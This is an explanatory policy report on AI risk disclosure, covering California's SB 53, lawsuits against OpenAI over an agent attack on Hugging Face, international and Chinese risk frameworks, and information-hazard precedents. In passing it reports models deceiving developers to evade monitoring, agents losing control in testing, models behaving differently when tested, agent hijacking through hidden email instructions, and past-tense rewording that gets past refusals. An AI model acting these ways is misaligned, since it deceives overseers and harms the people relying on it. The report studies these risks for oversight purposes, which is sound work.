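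When California's frontier AI transparency law was new, the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) had no official system for reporting incidents, only contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It has since opened an online portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Members of the public can also report incidents there, so a hospital could use it if a frontier model caused serious harm.

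Nobody can obtain the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through a public-records request. The legislature exempted them because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a strong reason to withhold a report on an attack still in progress, but a weaker one for an incident the developer dealt with a year ago, and the law treats both the same. The office or the attorney general can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks, so some officials may see much more than the public.

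#### The annual summary

From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The statute doesn't require the report to cover the assessments of internal use, so the public may never see even an anonymised version of those.

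In May 2026, the office's web page had instructions for submitting reports but no information on what the first summary would contain. The summary could give only a count of incidents, or it could describe what went wrong and which safeguards failed. A description would be far more useful to the hospital, even without names. Anonymity may be hard to maintain, because few companies train frontier models and the press has already covered some of the incidents.

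The summary could also be nearly empty, because the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow. It covers the following:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

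The attack on Hugging Face probably meets none of the first three criteria, since there are no reports that it injured anyone or did $1 billion of damage. Whether it meets the fourth depends on details such as whether the agents deceived OpenAI. In a complaint filed in November, the attorney general alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If few of those cases meet the definition, the first summary could be accurate while mentioning hardly any of them.

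Some incidents might also go unreported to the office. The office can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's, even if the federal rule doesn't require developers to tell the state. Developers could then follow the federal rule instead, and the state's summary would cover fewer incidents.

### The lawsuits of November 2026

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. Those allegations resemble violations that SB 53 punishes with fines of up to $1 million each, but the complaint's title page cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

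Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One maximum fine under SB 53 equals 400 such penalties. But the older laws let the state ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models, and they don't depend on whether the attack was a critical safety incident. The unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still become relevant.

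The complaint also shows how hard it can be to get information that a developer has kept private. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesman said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and worked constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported.

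Four advocacy groups had filed a broader suit days earlier against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, also under the unfair competition law. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that private groups can't sue over a breach of SB 53's reporting rules.

The groups use the companies' own warnings against them. For example, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a stock market filing in which Anthropic said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that frank disclosures are risky. SB 53 makes some disclosures compulsory, which reduces the temptation to say nothing, but it may also encourage developers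 to write them as blandly as the law allows.

### Who checks the developer's account

California doesn't require anyone independent to check a transparency report before or after publication. The office reviews incident reports, and the attorney general can sue if he learns of a violation. He may learn of one from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers or breaches of the law to him, to federal authorities or to certain colleagues. The protection doesn't cover telling the press. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, also requires the attorney general to publish anonymised information about these employee reports from 2027.

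New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, assigns oversight of large developers to an office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires independent audits from 2028. An auditor could compare a published summary with the full results and find omissions that the developer hadn't marked as redactions. That would help the hospital more than another document written by the developer alone.

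### Open-weight developers abroad

SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models or developers based outside California. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because the law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. On paper, a Chinese company that releases a large enough model to Californians has the same duties as OpenAI.

The law could miss many of these companies. Distillation or efficient training could keep a dangerous model below the computing threshold. A developer that exceeds the threshold but earns $500 million or less has to publish only the basic report. A small AI company may therefore not have to summarise its risk assessments, while a model team inside a large technology group would, because the group's revenue counts towards the $500 million.

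Outsiders also can't easily check how much computing power a foreign company used. The legislature anticipated part of this problem and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

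Enforcement would be harder still. The attorney general would have to bring a civil case against a company that might have no staff or property in the United States, and he might not be able to collect the fine even if he won. He would have more influence over a company that sells online access to Americans, because it could lose those customers, than over one that only gives away its model weights.

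The reporting rules also work poorly for open-weight models after release. A developer must report an incident after discovering it, but it may never find out what people do with private copies. If someone else removes a model's refusals and shares the result, the original developer doesn't have to publish a new transparency report, because it didn't deploy that version. The person who altered the model doesn't have to publish one either, unless they count as a frontier developer. A hospital that finds the altered copy online may therefore get no account of its risks.

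## International and Chinese risk frameworks

California and the EU can make some developers disclose what they know about a model, but they have little power over a foreign company that only gives its weights away. The hospital can also consult documents that don't depend on either law: a joint report on AI risks by scientists from many countries, companies' answers to a questionnaire designed for the G7, and Chinese institutions' national framework and tests of named models.

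### The International AI Safety Report

At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, governments asked for a shared scientific report on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. The UK government commissioned the second edition, which came out on 3 February 2026, according to IISD, an international policy institute. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the team of more than 30 writers.

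Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had full discretion over the content of their report. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback. The countries included China but not the United States, although several of the writers work at American universities. The companies that reviewed the text included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. The British government is the most closely involved, since it also supplies part of the secretariat through AISI.

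Bengio and colleagues describe the kind of evidence they have, but they don't grade its strength on a formal scale of the kind medical reviewers often use. They consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media, for example. For risks that depend on future abilities, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also list evidence gaps by subject, and put an asterisk on any reference that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one.

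Bengio and colleagues show that the success rate of agent hijacking attacks fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but remained relatively high when attackers had ten attempts. A hospital worried about these attacks can tell from the asterisks, which indicate who wrote a study, that the figures come from industry. It can't tell from them whether the companies ran the tests well.

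#### Why it doesn't rate models

The hospital won't find a rating of GLM-5.2 in the report, which came out four months before that model and considered only evidence published before December 2025. The report doesn't rate earlier models either, because Bengio and colleagues were writing for policymakers, who need to plan for models that don't exist yet. Diplomacy may also have been a reason, since so many countries would have struggled to support a table ranking American and Chinese models.

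Some risks also arise because several sectors rely on the same few models, so one flaw can cause failures in all of them. A profile of one model might describe the flaw accurately without showing that it would cause half the hospitals in a region to fail at the same time.

The report is therefore more useful for its definitions than for choosing a product, but the EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. By systemic risks they mean the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as job losses or weaker critical thinking. Under the Act, a criminal attack on hundreds of hospitals could be a systemic risk, but Bengio and colleagues would call it malicious use.

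The second edition also covers less than the first. Bengio and colleagues concentrated on risks from the most advanced AI and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, so the hospital would need another source on leaks of patient data.

#### The gap between tests and real use

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that a model's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. One cause is that a benchmark may not measure the ability it is meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model can sometimes find the right answer by a shortcut. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and may behave differently in each. In addition, testers can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model.

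Two of the studies they cite are directly relevant to the hospital's plans. In one, researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found that models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. In the other, researchers trained models to sound warm or empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

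Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model to write kinder letters to patients. If the original made errors in 5% of its answers, the new version might make them in 15% to 35%, while the benchmark scores in its profile might hardly change. To detect such an increase, the hospital would have to test the new version on its own letters.

The gap matters more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. Kimi K3 completed one full attack on a simulated network, which proved that it had the skill. Good behaviour in a safety test proves much less, because a model may fail when someone words the request differently. Bengio and colleagues mention that putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get past some models' refusals.

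#### Open weights

Much of what Bengio and colleagues write about open weights agrees with NTIA's 2024 report, but they add three points. Attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so publishing weights can affect people who never download them. A site such as Hugging Face can significantly hinder casual misusers by removing a dangerous model. They also report that filtering harmful examples out of the training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added later, though the model may lose some useful abilities.

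The report's advice to developers is fairly direct, although it makes no specific policy recommendations. Before publishing weights, a developer should run the tests it would use for a closed model, plus additional tests that account for fine-tuning by criminals. OpenAI tested maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. A hospital could ask any supplier of an open-weight model whether the developer ran a similar test.

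Bengio and colleagues also estimated in 2025 that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of leading open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. AISI's 2026 estimate of a shorter lag was specific to hacking, so it doesn't show that the general gap has narrowed.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 later asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that compares its members' policies, to find a way to monitor who follows the code. The OECD's resulting *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, launched on 7 February 2025, is a questionnaire based on the code's 11 actions.

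CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists seven areas covered by the original questionnaire: risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and human and global interests. Most of the opening questions on risk in OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* are open-ended. An organisation explains how it classifies AI risks, how it identifies them throughout a system's life, and how it tests whether a system is ready to leave development. It also gives a yes-or-no answer on whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks.

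The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete. Organisations describe their own practices and don't have to measure anything new.

#### Who has answered

The OECD publishes the answers in full on its website, under each organisation's name. By 19 November 2026 it had listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. The second version of the scheme is also open to organisations that use AI systems without developing them, so the hospital could submit a report. The list includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea.

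No organisation from China has reported, so the hospital will find no answers from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. The French open-weight developer Mistral hasn't reported either. Because participation is voluntary, a missing report doesn't show that a developer manages risks badly.

#### What an answer looks like

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question on classifying risks by summarising the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework tracks several categories of risk and uses a scorecard to record a model's capability in each and the risk that remains after safeguards. A model with a "High" capability score must have sufficient safeguards. The report explains how OpenAI classifies its models but does not give the scores for any particular model.

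Anthropic (2025) answered the same question by referring readers to its Transparency Hub. The hub may contain more detail than a form would, but Anthropic can change it after the OECD publishes the answer. A buyer comparing the two companies also has to look outside the common form, which was meant to make comparison easier.

The OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the answers, according to its website. Organisations have to leave out confidential information themselves, and the published terms don't require them to mark what they omitted, whereas California's redaction rule generally would. A large developer that gave a false answer about catastrophic risk might still break California's ban on misleading statements, but most of the organisations on the list are not frontier developers.

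#### Studies of the answers

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* examines reports from the first 20 organisations to submit them. The OECD found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for assessing risks to society as a whole. But large firms also have more staff to write about their practices, so readers can't tell from the reports alone whether those practices are more advanced or just better described.

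*A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) attributes the wide variation among the reports partly to the unstructured form, and notes that organisations often cited EU legislation as an influence on their practices. Some answers may therefore overlap with what a company has already prepared for the European Commission, although the public can read the answers and can't read a Model Report.

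The most detailed study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), combined the submissions with surveys and interviews. The researchers, writing for the think tank Brookings, are hopeful that the framework could improve risk management and let business customers compare AI products. The submissions they list vary in length, from 10 pages for the Japanese company ABEJA to 18 for Hitachi and 23 for Amazon. A hospital would struggle to compare two companies if one answered in a paragraph and the other in several pages, though length is a poor measure of quality.

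Surveys and interviews can clarify what companies meant by their answers. A researcher would need a company's internal records, or at least published test results, to learn whether it tests its models as it claims.

### China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

China released the second version of its national AI safety framework on 15 September 2025. According to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025), the national computer emergency response centre led the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) adds that research organisations and leading companies helped. The framework is official, but Bengio and colleagues class it as non-binding guidance.

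The framework separates risks in the technology itself from risks in how people use it, and adds a third group, "derivative" risks to society. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives examples from the first version, including job losses, data centres' electricity use, students losing their creativity by relying on AI and, in extreme scenarios, AI developing self-awareness beyond human control.

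Sheehan and Singer (2025) analyse the second version in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They see a significant change in the risks it covers, which now include effects on the labour market and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both risks also appear in Western lists, and NIST's list includes the weapons risk. The Chinese Communist Party's concern with "information content risks" has not changed.

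That concern limits how far Chinese and Western definitions can agree. In CAISI's tests, a model loses marks for repeating misleading claims that the Party favours, while a developer in China has reason to worry about a model that contradicts the Party. Both sides could describe their test as a check for harmful content, so a hospital that saw only that label would not know which answers had passed.

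#### How it grades risk

The second version also has a rubric for grading risks, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. The same model can therefore get different grades in different settings. For example, it poses less risk when one hospital clerk uses it to draft letters than when every ward uses it to suggest treatments.

This makes sense for a regulator or a hospital manager, because the harm from a mistake depends on the setting. But a developer then can't give a model a single grade that holds for every buyer. The hospital would have to grade its own use, and would still need test results to do so, because the rubric can't show how often a particular model gets doses wrong.

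#### What it says about open models

Sheehan and Singer find that the framework shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of control over AI. Geopolitechs lists small open-source models, which made it easier for people to start using AI, among the developments that led to the revision. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, so the drafters' concern about the abuse of open-source models extends to their own country's products.

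Non-binding guidance can't stop a company from publishing weights, but it can influence what the company does beforehand. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the framework contains detailed technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. Bengio and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies also made voluntary pledges in December 2024, which an industry alliance coordinated and updated in 2025. However, SemiAnalysis later found that very few models from leading Chinese companies came with published safety results, so the hospital usually can't tell whether these recommendations and pledges led to any tests.

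### Chinese tests of named models

Some Chinese institutions publish test results. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report on recent models from Chinese and Western developers. It covers seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

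The laboratory sorted its findings with two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that is too high to accept. They create three zones:

- green, where a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it
- yellow, where the model needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release
- red, where the developer should suspend the model's development or release.

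No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

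A hospital manager can understand a colour more easily than a score with a standard error, but models with very different scores can share a colour. If the yellow line is at 40 points and the red line at 80, models that score 41 and 79 are both yellow, though the second has almost reached the point where its developer should stop. The colour also depends on where the laboratory drew the lines, so a reader needs the underlying scores to judge how close a model came to the red line.

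*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the laboratory's update of 15 February, covers five areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks and collusion. It adds more complex hacking scenarios and tests of whether one language model can persuade another. The laboratory also studied "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools, and tried several countermeasures. Mis-evolution might matter to the hospital if it planned to let an agent keep notes on its work from week to week.

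Both editions came out before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they can't show which zone those models would be in. The hacking result from July 2025 is especially out of date because the best models improved so much in the following year.

#### How close the testers are to the state

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that also develops open-weight models, which gives it two possible reasons to judge Chinese models leniently, much as CAISI has a political reason to judge them harshly. The lab cites Inspect, the testing software published by the UK's AISI. Testers in different countries can repeat one another's work more easily if they use the same software and share their questions and settings.

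Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's national academy, worked with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance on another set of tests for advanced AI. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) presents the tests as a framework for both evaluation and governance.

Concordia AI is further from the government. Tse and colleagues, some of whom are on its staff, describe it as an independent social enterprise. It worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory on the framework behind the July 2025 tests and ran the biological and chemical tests. Concordia AI and Z.ai also wrote the framework for open-weight models together, which a buyer should know before relying on Concordia AI's view of a Z.ai model.

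Concordia AI has since launched its own monitoring platform. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform tracks models from 15 leading developers, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, in four areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025.

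Concordia AI argues that developers' assessments of their own models aren't standardised or independently verified, and that one-off tests by outsiders don't show how risks change over time. Regular monitoring of many developers would address both problems. It could also help the hospital compare Chinese open-weight models with American ones, which is where CAISI's reports are weakest for its purposes.

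### Choosing a model with these documents

The table shows what the hospital could learn from each kind of document.

| The hospital's question | International AI Safety Report | Hiroshima answers | Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong? | Shared definitions, with the evidence for each risk | The risks that each company chooses to describe | Five to seven severe risks |
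| How does this developer manage risks? | Common practices, with some examples | The company's own description | Little or nothing |
| How did this model perform? | No rating | Often nothing specific | Results for the models tested |
| How recent is the information? | Evidence from before December 2025 | Depends on the company's latest report | July 2025 and February 2026 |

China's framework would fit best in the same column as the International AI Safety Report, since it also defines risks without rating products. A supplier's claim to follow the framework is weak evidence about a model, for the same reason that a claim to follow NIST's profile is.

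The documents are more useful together. Suppose the hospital wants an agent to sort incoming email. Bengio and colleagues report that hijacking attacks still succeeded fairly often in 2025, so the hospital has good reason to ask about them. It might learn from a Hiroshima report that the developer tests for hijacking before release. Neither document would give the success rate of attacks on the model it wants to install, and Shanghai AI Laboratory did not list hijacking among its areas.

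The hospital could then ask the developer for the results of the tests described in the Hiroshima report, along with the exact version of the model tested and the safeguards that were on during testing. If the developer can't produce them, the hospital should give the developer's description of careful testing very little weight.

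## When publishing a risk assessment can itself cause harm

A developer might answer the hospital's request by saying that its test results are too dangerous to share. Some results are, but the hospital can't easily tell whether the developer is refusing out of caution or convenience. The US government has had to make similar judgements about chemical plants, influenza research and weapons tests, and it handled the three cases very differently.

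### Three kinds of hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists about thirty ways true information can do harm, three of which are relevant to AI assessments.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. Testers would create one by publishing the exact wording of a prompt that defeated a model's refusals, or the model's full answer to a dangerous question. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person could work out in detail. Sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough to create one. Testers could do this without giving any instructions, by reporting that a certain unusual kind of request nearly always works.

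An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that people could already find. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and must search for a good one, so narrowing the search helps them. A table that ranks downloadable models by hacking ability would help a criminal choose one, even if every score was already public.

Redaction works best against data hazards, because an assessor can black out the details and leave the rest. But redaction can make an attention hazard worse. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary may infer from them that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

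An assessor can use Bostrom's catalogue of these hazards to see what might go wrong. Deciding what to publish also requires weighing the hazards against the benefits of publishing, which Bostrom did not set out to do.

### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

After the Bhopal disaster in India and several large accidents at American plants in the 1980s, Congress required the most dangerous plants to write risk management plans, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan estimates what a worst-case accident would do, including how far a toxic cloud could travel and how many people live within that distance. More than 15,000 plants had to write one.

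The EPA wanted to put the plans online so that neighbours could press plants to become safer. The FBI and others objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for a target. Congress responded with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which exempted the worst-case data from freedom-of-information requests for a year. During that year the president had to assess the risk of posting the data online and the safety benefits of disclosure, then issue rules based on both.

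#### The rule

The rule that followed was still in force in August 2026, according to *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. Anyone can read the worst-case data on paper in at least 50 reading rooms across the country. Each month they can see data for up to ten plants, and they can also see data for every plant that might affect the district where they live or work. They must show photo identification and sign in, and they can't copy or remove the documents.

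The limit of ten plants a month barely hinders someone who is curious about a few plants, but it makes a national database very hard to assemble, because one person would need 125 years to read about all 15,000.

Less sensitive details, such as the wind speed assumed in a plant's assessment and the plant's safety systems, are online. People can also check online whether a worst-case accident might reach an address, but not which plant it would involve. Officials are not allowed to publish state or national rankings of plants based on the data. Under the 1999 Act, an official who wilfully breaks the restrictions can be fined up to $1 million a year in total, but not imprisoned. Plant owners can still publish their own data.

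#### The reasons

The EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000) explained the government's decision. The evidence for disclosure came mainly from an earlier programme that published factories' toxic emissions. Plants that the press had named as the worst polluters cut their emissions significantly more than others did. Critics thought that costs and regulation explained most of the cuts. Another problem is that a plant picked out for an unusually bad year would probably improve anyway. The agencies' partial answer was that even plants with fairly low emissions cut them more if they had received bad press.

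There was also little evidence of danger. The agencies knew of no successful attack of this kind in the United States, only of two plots that police had stopped. They argued that a deliberate release could be far worse than an accident, and that posting the data would increase the risk at once, while safety improvements would take time. They did not try to estimate the lives saved or lost under each option, because they lacked the data to do so.

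Several critics objected that much of the information was already public. Many companies had included worst-case figures in online summaries, and a skilled person could calculate others. The agencies replied that the summaries varied too much to search or compare, and that the calculations took effort and knowledge. In their view, the danger came from having everything in one reliable, searchable collection, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

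Another critic said that, by the same logic, the government should hide baseball schedules and stadium capacities. The agencies answered that an attacker could turn a chemical plant into a weapon, and that the worst-case data described the people, area and buildings such an attack would hit. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about terrorists' aims that outsiders could not check.

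#### The results

The EPA reports that the government set up 55 reading rooms. In 2003 the agency also proposed removing worst-case details from the companies' summaries, according to ISHN's *EPA wants to revise risk management plans* (2003). It is unclear how many people use the rooms, although the EPA asked some state and local agencies for visitor numbers when it renewed the scheme's paperwork in 2022.

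It is hard to show that the rule prevented an attack. There had been none before it, so a lack of attacks since then would prove little. It is just as hard to estimate how many accidents a public database would have prevented.

The restrictions still allow useful statistics. The Congressional Research Service (2020) produced state-by-state figures using thresholds of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 people at risk. Residents can learn from such figures how serious the danger is in their state without anyone publishing a list of targets.

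### Two influenza papers

In 2011, research teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Both teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza in much the same way as people. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the journals should publish the papers.

The board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists and health officials who needed the details would get them privately. The board's advice became public on 20 December 2011. It argued that even a small chance of misuse was a strong reason for caution because a pandemic could do so much harm.

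Officials never set up a way to share the details privately, because they could not quickly settle who qualified to receive them or how to send them without breaching laws on exports and access to information. Meanwhile, laboratories that monitor bird flu wanted to know which mutations to look for. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

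The board considered revised versions on 29 and 30 March 2012. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing the Wisconsin paper and by 12 to 6 in favour of communicating the methods and results of the Rotterdam one. The majority now thought the details would not immediately enable misuse and might improve surveillance. The Rotterdam team had also clarified that its virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested. The minority still feared that the Rotterdam paper could help someone do harm. One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting had been one-sided. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

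Redaction could have protected only the data. The Rotterdam team had described its main result at a conference in September 2011, so other scientists already knew that such a virus was possible. The case also shows that a redacted paper is a poor compromise unless someone arranges for the right people to see the rest. The chemical-plant rule did provide some access to withheld information, through reading rooms.

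### The Pentagon's weapons-test reports

In 2026 the Pentagon office that independently tests new weapons removed all its public reports from its website. Readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see them, according to Air Force Times. A department official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to turn the reports into detailed profiles of the military's weaknesses.

The concern is plausible. In 2000, the EPA and the Justice Department argued that scattered data were fairly safe because compiling them took effort and skill. AI models reduce the need for both. This is a reason to be more careful with small details, but it also makes keeping a compiled version offline less useful if the separate pieces remain public.

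Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation. They argued that publishing the office's annual reports to Congress, as the law requires, helps get faults fixed before service members are hurt or killed. Gabe Murphy of the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense was suspicious because the office had lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget after a 2025 order, and the department had then proposed a $1.5 trillion budget for 2027. He thought Congress would now know much less when deciding which programmes to fund.

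Some of the reports had been public for years, which is a better objection to withdrawing them than the timing, since the timing doesn't prove a bad motive. A foreign government that wanted the reports has probably kept copies, so the people most likely to lose access are American taxpayers and journalists. The Pentagon also withdrew whole reports instead of removing the details that worried it. In 2000, by contrast, the EPA and the Justice Department published their assessments, received 68 comments and responded to the criticism in public.

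An AI agency could use the Pentagon's argument to withhold any assessment, because someone could combine almost any true detail with others. To be convincing, the agency would need to say what kind of detail worried it and what a reader could do by combining that detail with other information. No official has given such an explanation for the apparent halt in CAISI's reports on named models.

### Who gains more from disclosure

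In all three cases, officials had to judge whether publication would help attackers or defenders more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks this judgement into separate questions. It is about AI research papers, but the questions apply equally well to risk assessments.

A publication helps an attacker only if they can use it and would not have learned the same information anyway. The most expert attackers may discover the information themselves, and beginners may not understand it. Attackers between these extremes gain the most, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. This zone is wider for finished code, which also helps people with little skill, than for a scientific insight, which mainly helps skilled people.

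Defenders also gain only if the information is new to them and they can use it. There must be a fix, and it must reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

Security researchers have good reason to publish flaws in ordinary software after giving its maker time to fix them. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, and attackers may well find the flaw without help. A flaw in a lock can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

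Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which no software patch can fix. Their analysis covers only the effects on security, so other benefits, such as a hospital learning that a model summarises notes badly, would have to be added separately.

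#### Applying this to open-weight models

One of the best reasons to publish a software flaw is to get it patched, but developers can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Defenders can sometimes protect against a flaw without changing the model, however.

Suppose testers find that a model often obeys instructions hidden in emails. A hospital using the model can respond by requiring a person's approval before the model sends messages or opens patient records. Each user has to make that change separately, and will do so only if they know about the problem, so publishing the success rate of such attacks helps defenders a great deal. The text of the most effective attack would add little for the hospital, and attackers could use it the same day.

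If testers find that a model is good at breaking into networks, a hospital can install security updates faster and watch its network more closely, even though it can't control a copy on a criminal's computer. Defences against a new disease are slower and less certain, so detailed findings about biological weapons help defenders less.

The worst thing to publish is step-by-step instructions for removing a model's refusals. The only defenders who need them are the few researchers who design better safeguards, and those researchers can get the instructions privately.

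#### Can't attackers run the tests themselves?

Some people reply that secrecy is pointless because attackers can test an open-weight model for themselves. Two master's students at Brown University made a similar argument in 2019. After OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, they built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. Attackers don't need to rebuild an open-weight model, because they can download the weights.

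Shevlane and Dafoe accept that independent discovery reduces the harm of publishing, but they object to considering only the most capable attackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 20 open-weight models and testing one properly takes 50 hours. An intelligence agency could spend the 1,000 hours needed to test them all, but a small criminal gang might have time for only two. If the gang chose them at random, it would have a 10% chance of testing the best model. With a published ranking, it could identify that model immediately.

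Even without a government's ranking, a real gang would have some idea which models are better at hacking, because newer and larger models usually do better and developers advertise their scores. The ranking would therefore help the gang less than the example suggests. A prompt that testers had spent weeks perfecting would save it far more work.

The hospital probably can't run the tests itself, so it gains more from a published score than an expert attacker does. The reply is therefore a good argument for publishing overall scores, but it offers little support for publishing attack methods.

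A similar argument for publishing is that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard it, since every research group could use it to justify publishing first. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

### Reporting tests without the dangerous parts

Tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons are the hardest to report safely. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer developers a standard for doing so in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which they wrote after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover the threat, how the testers built and graded the test, how they ran the model, its results, the comparison with human performance, and how the developer interpreted the outcome.

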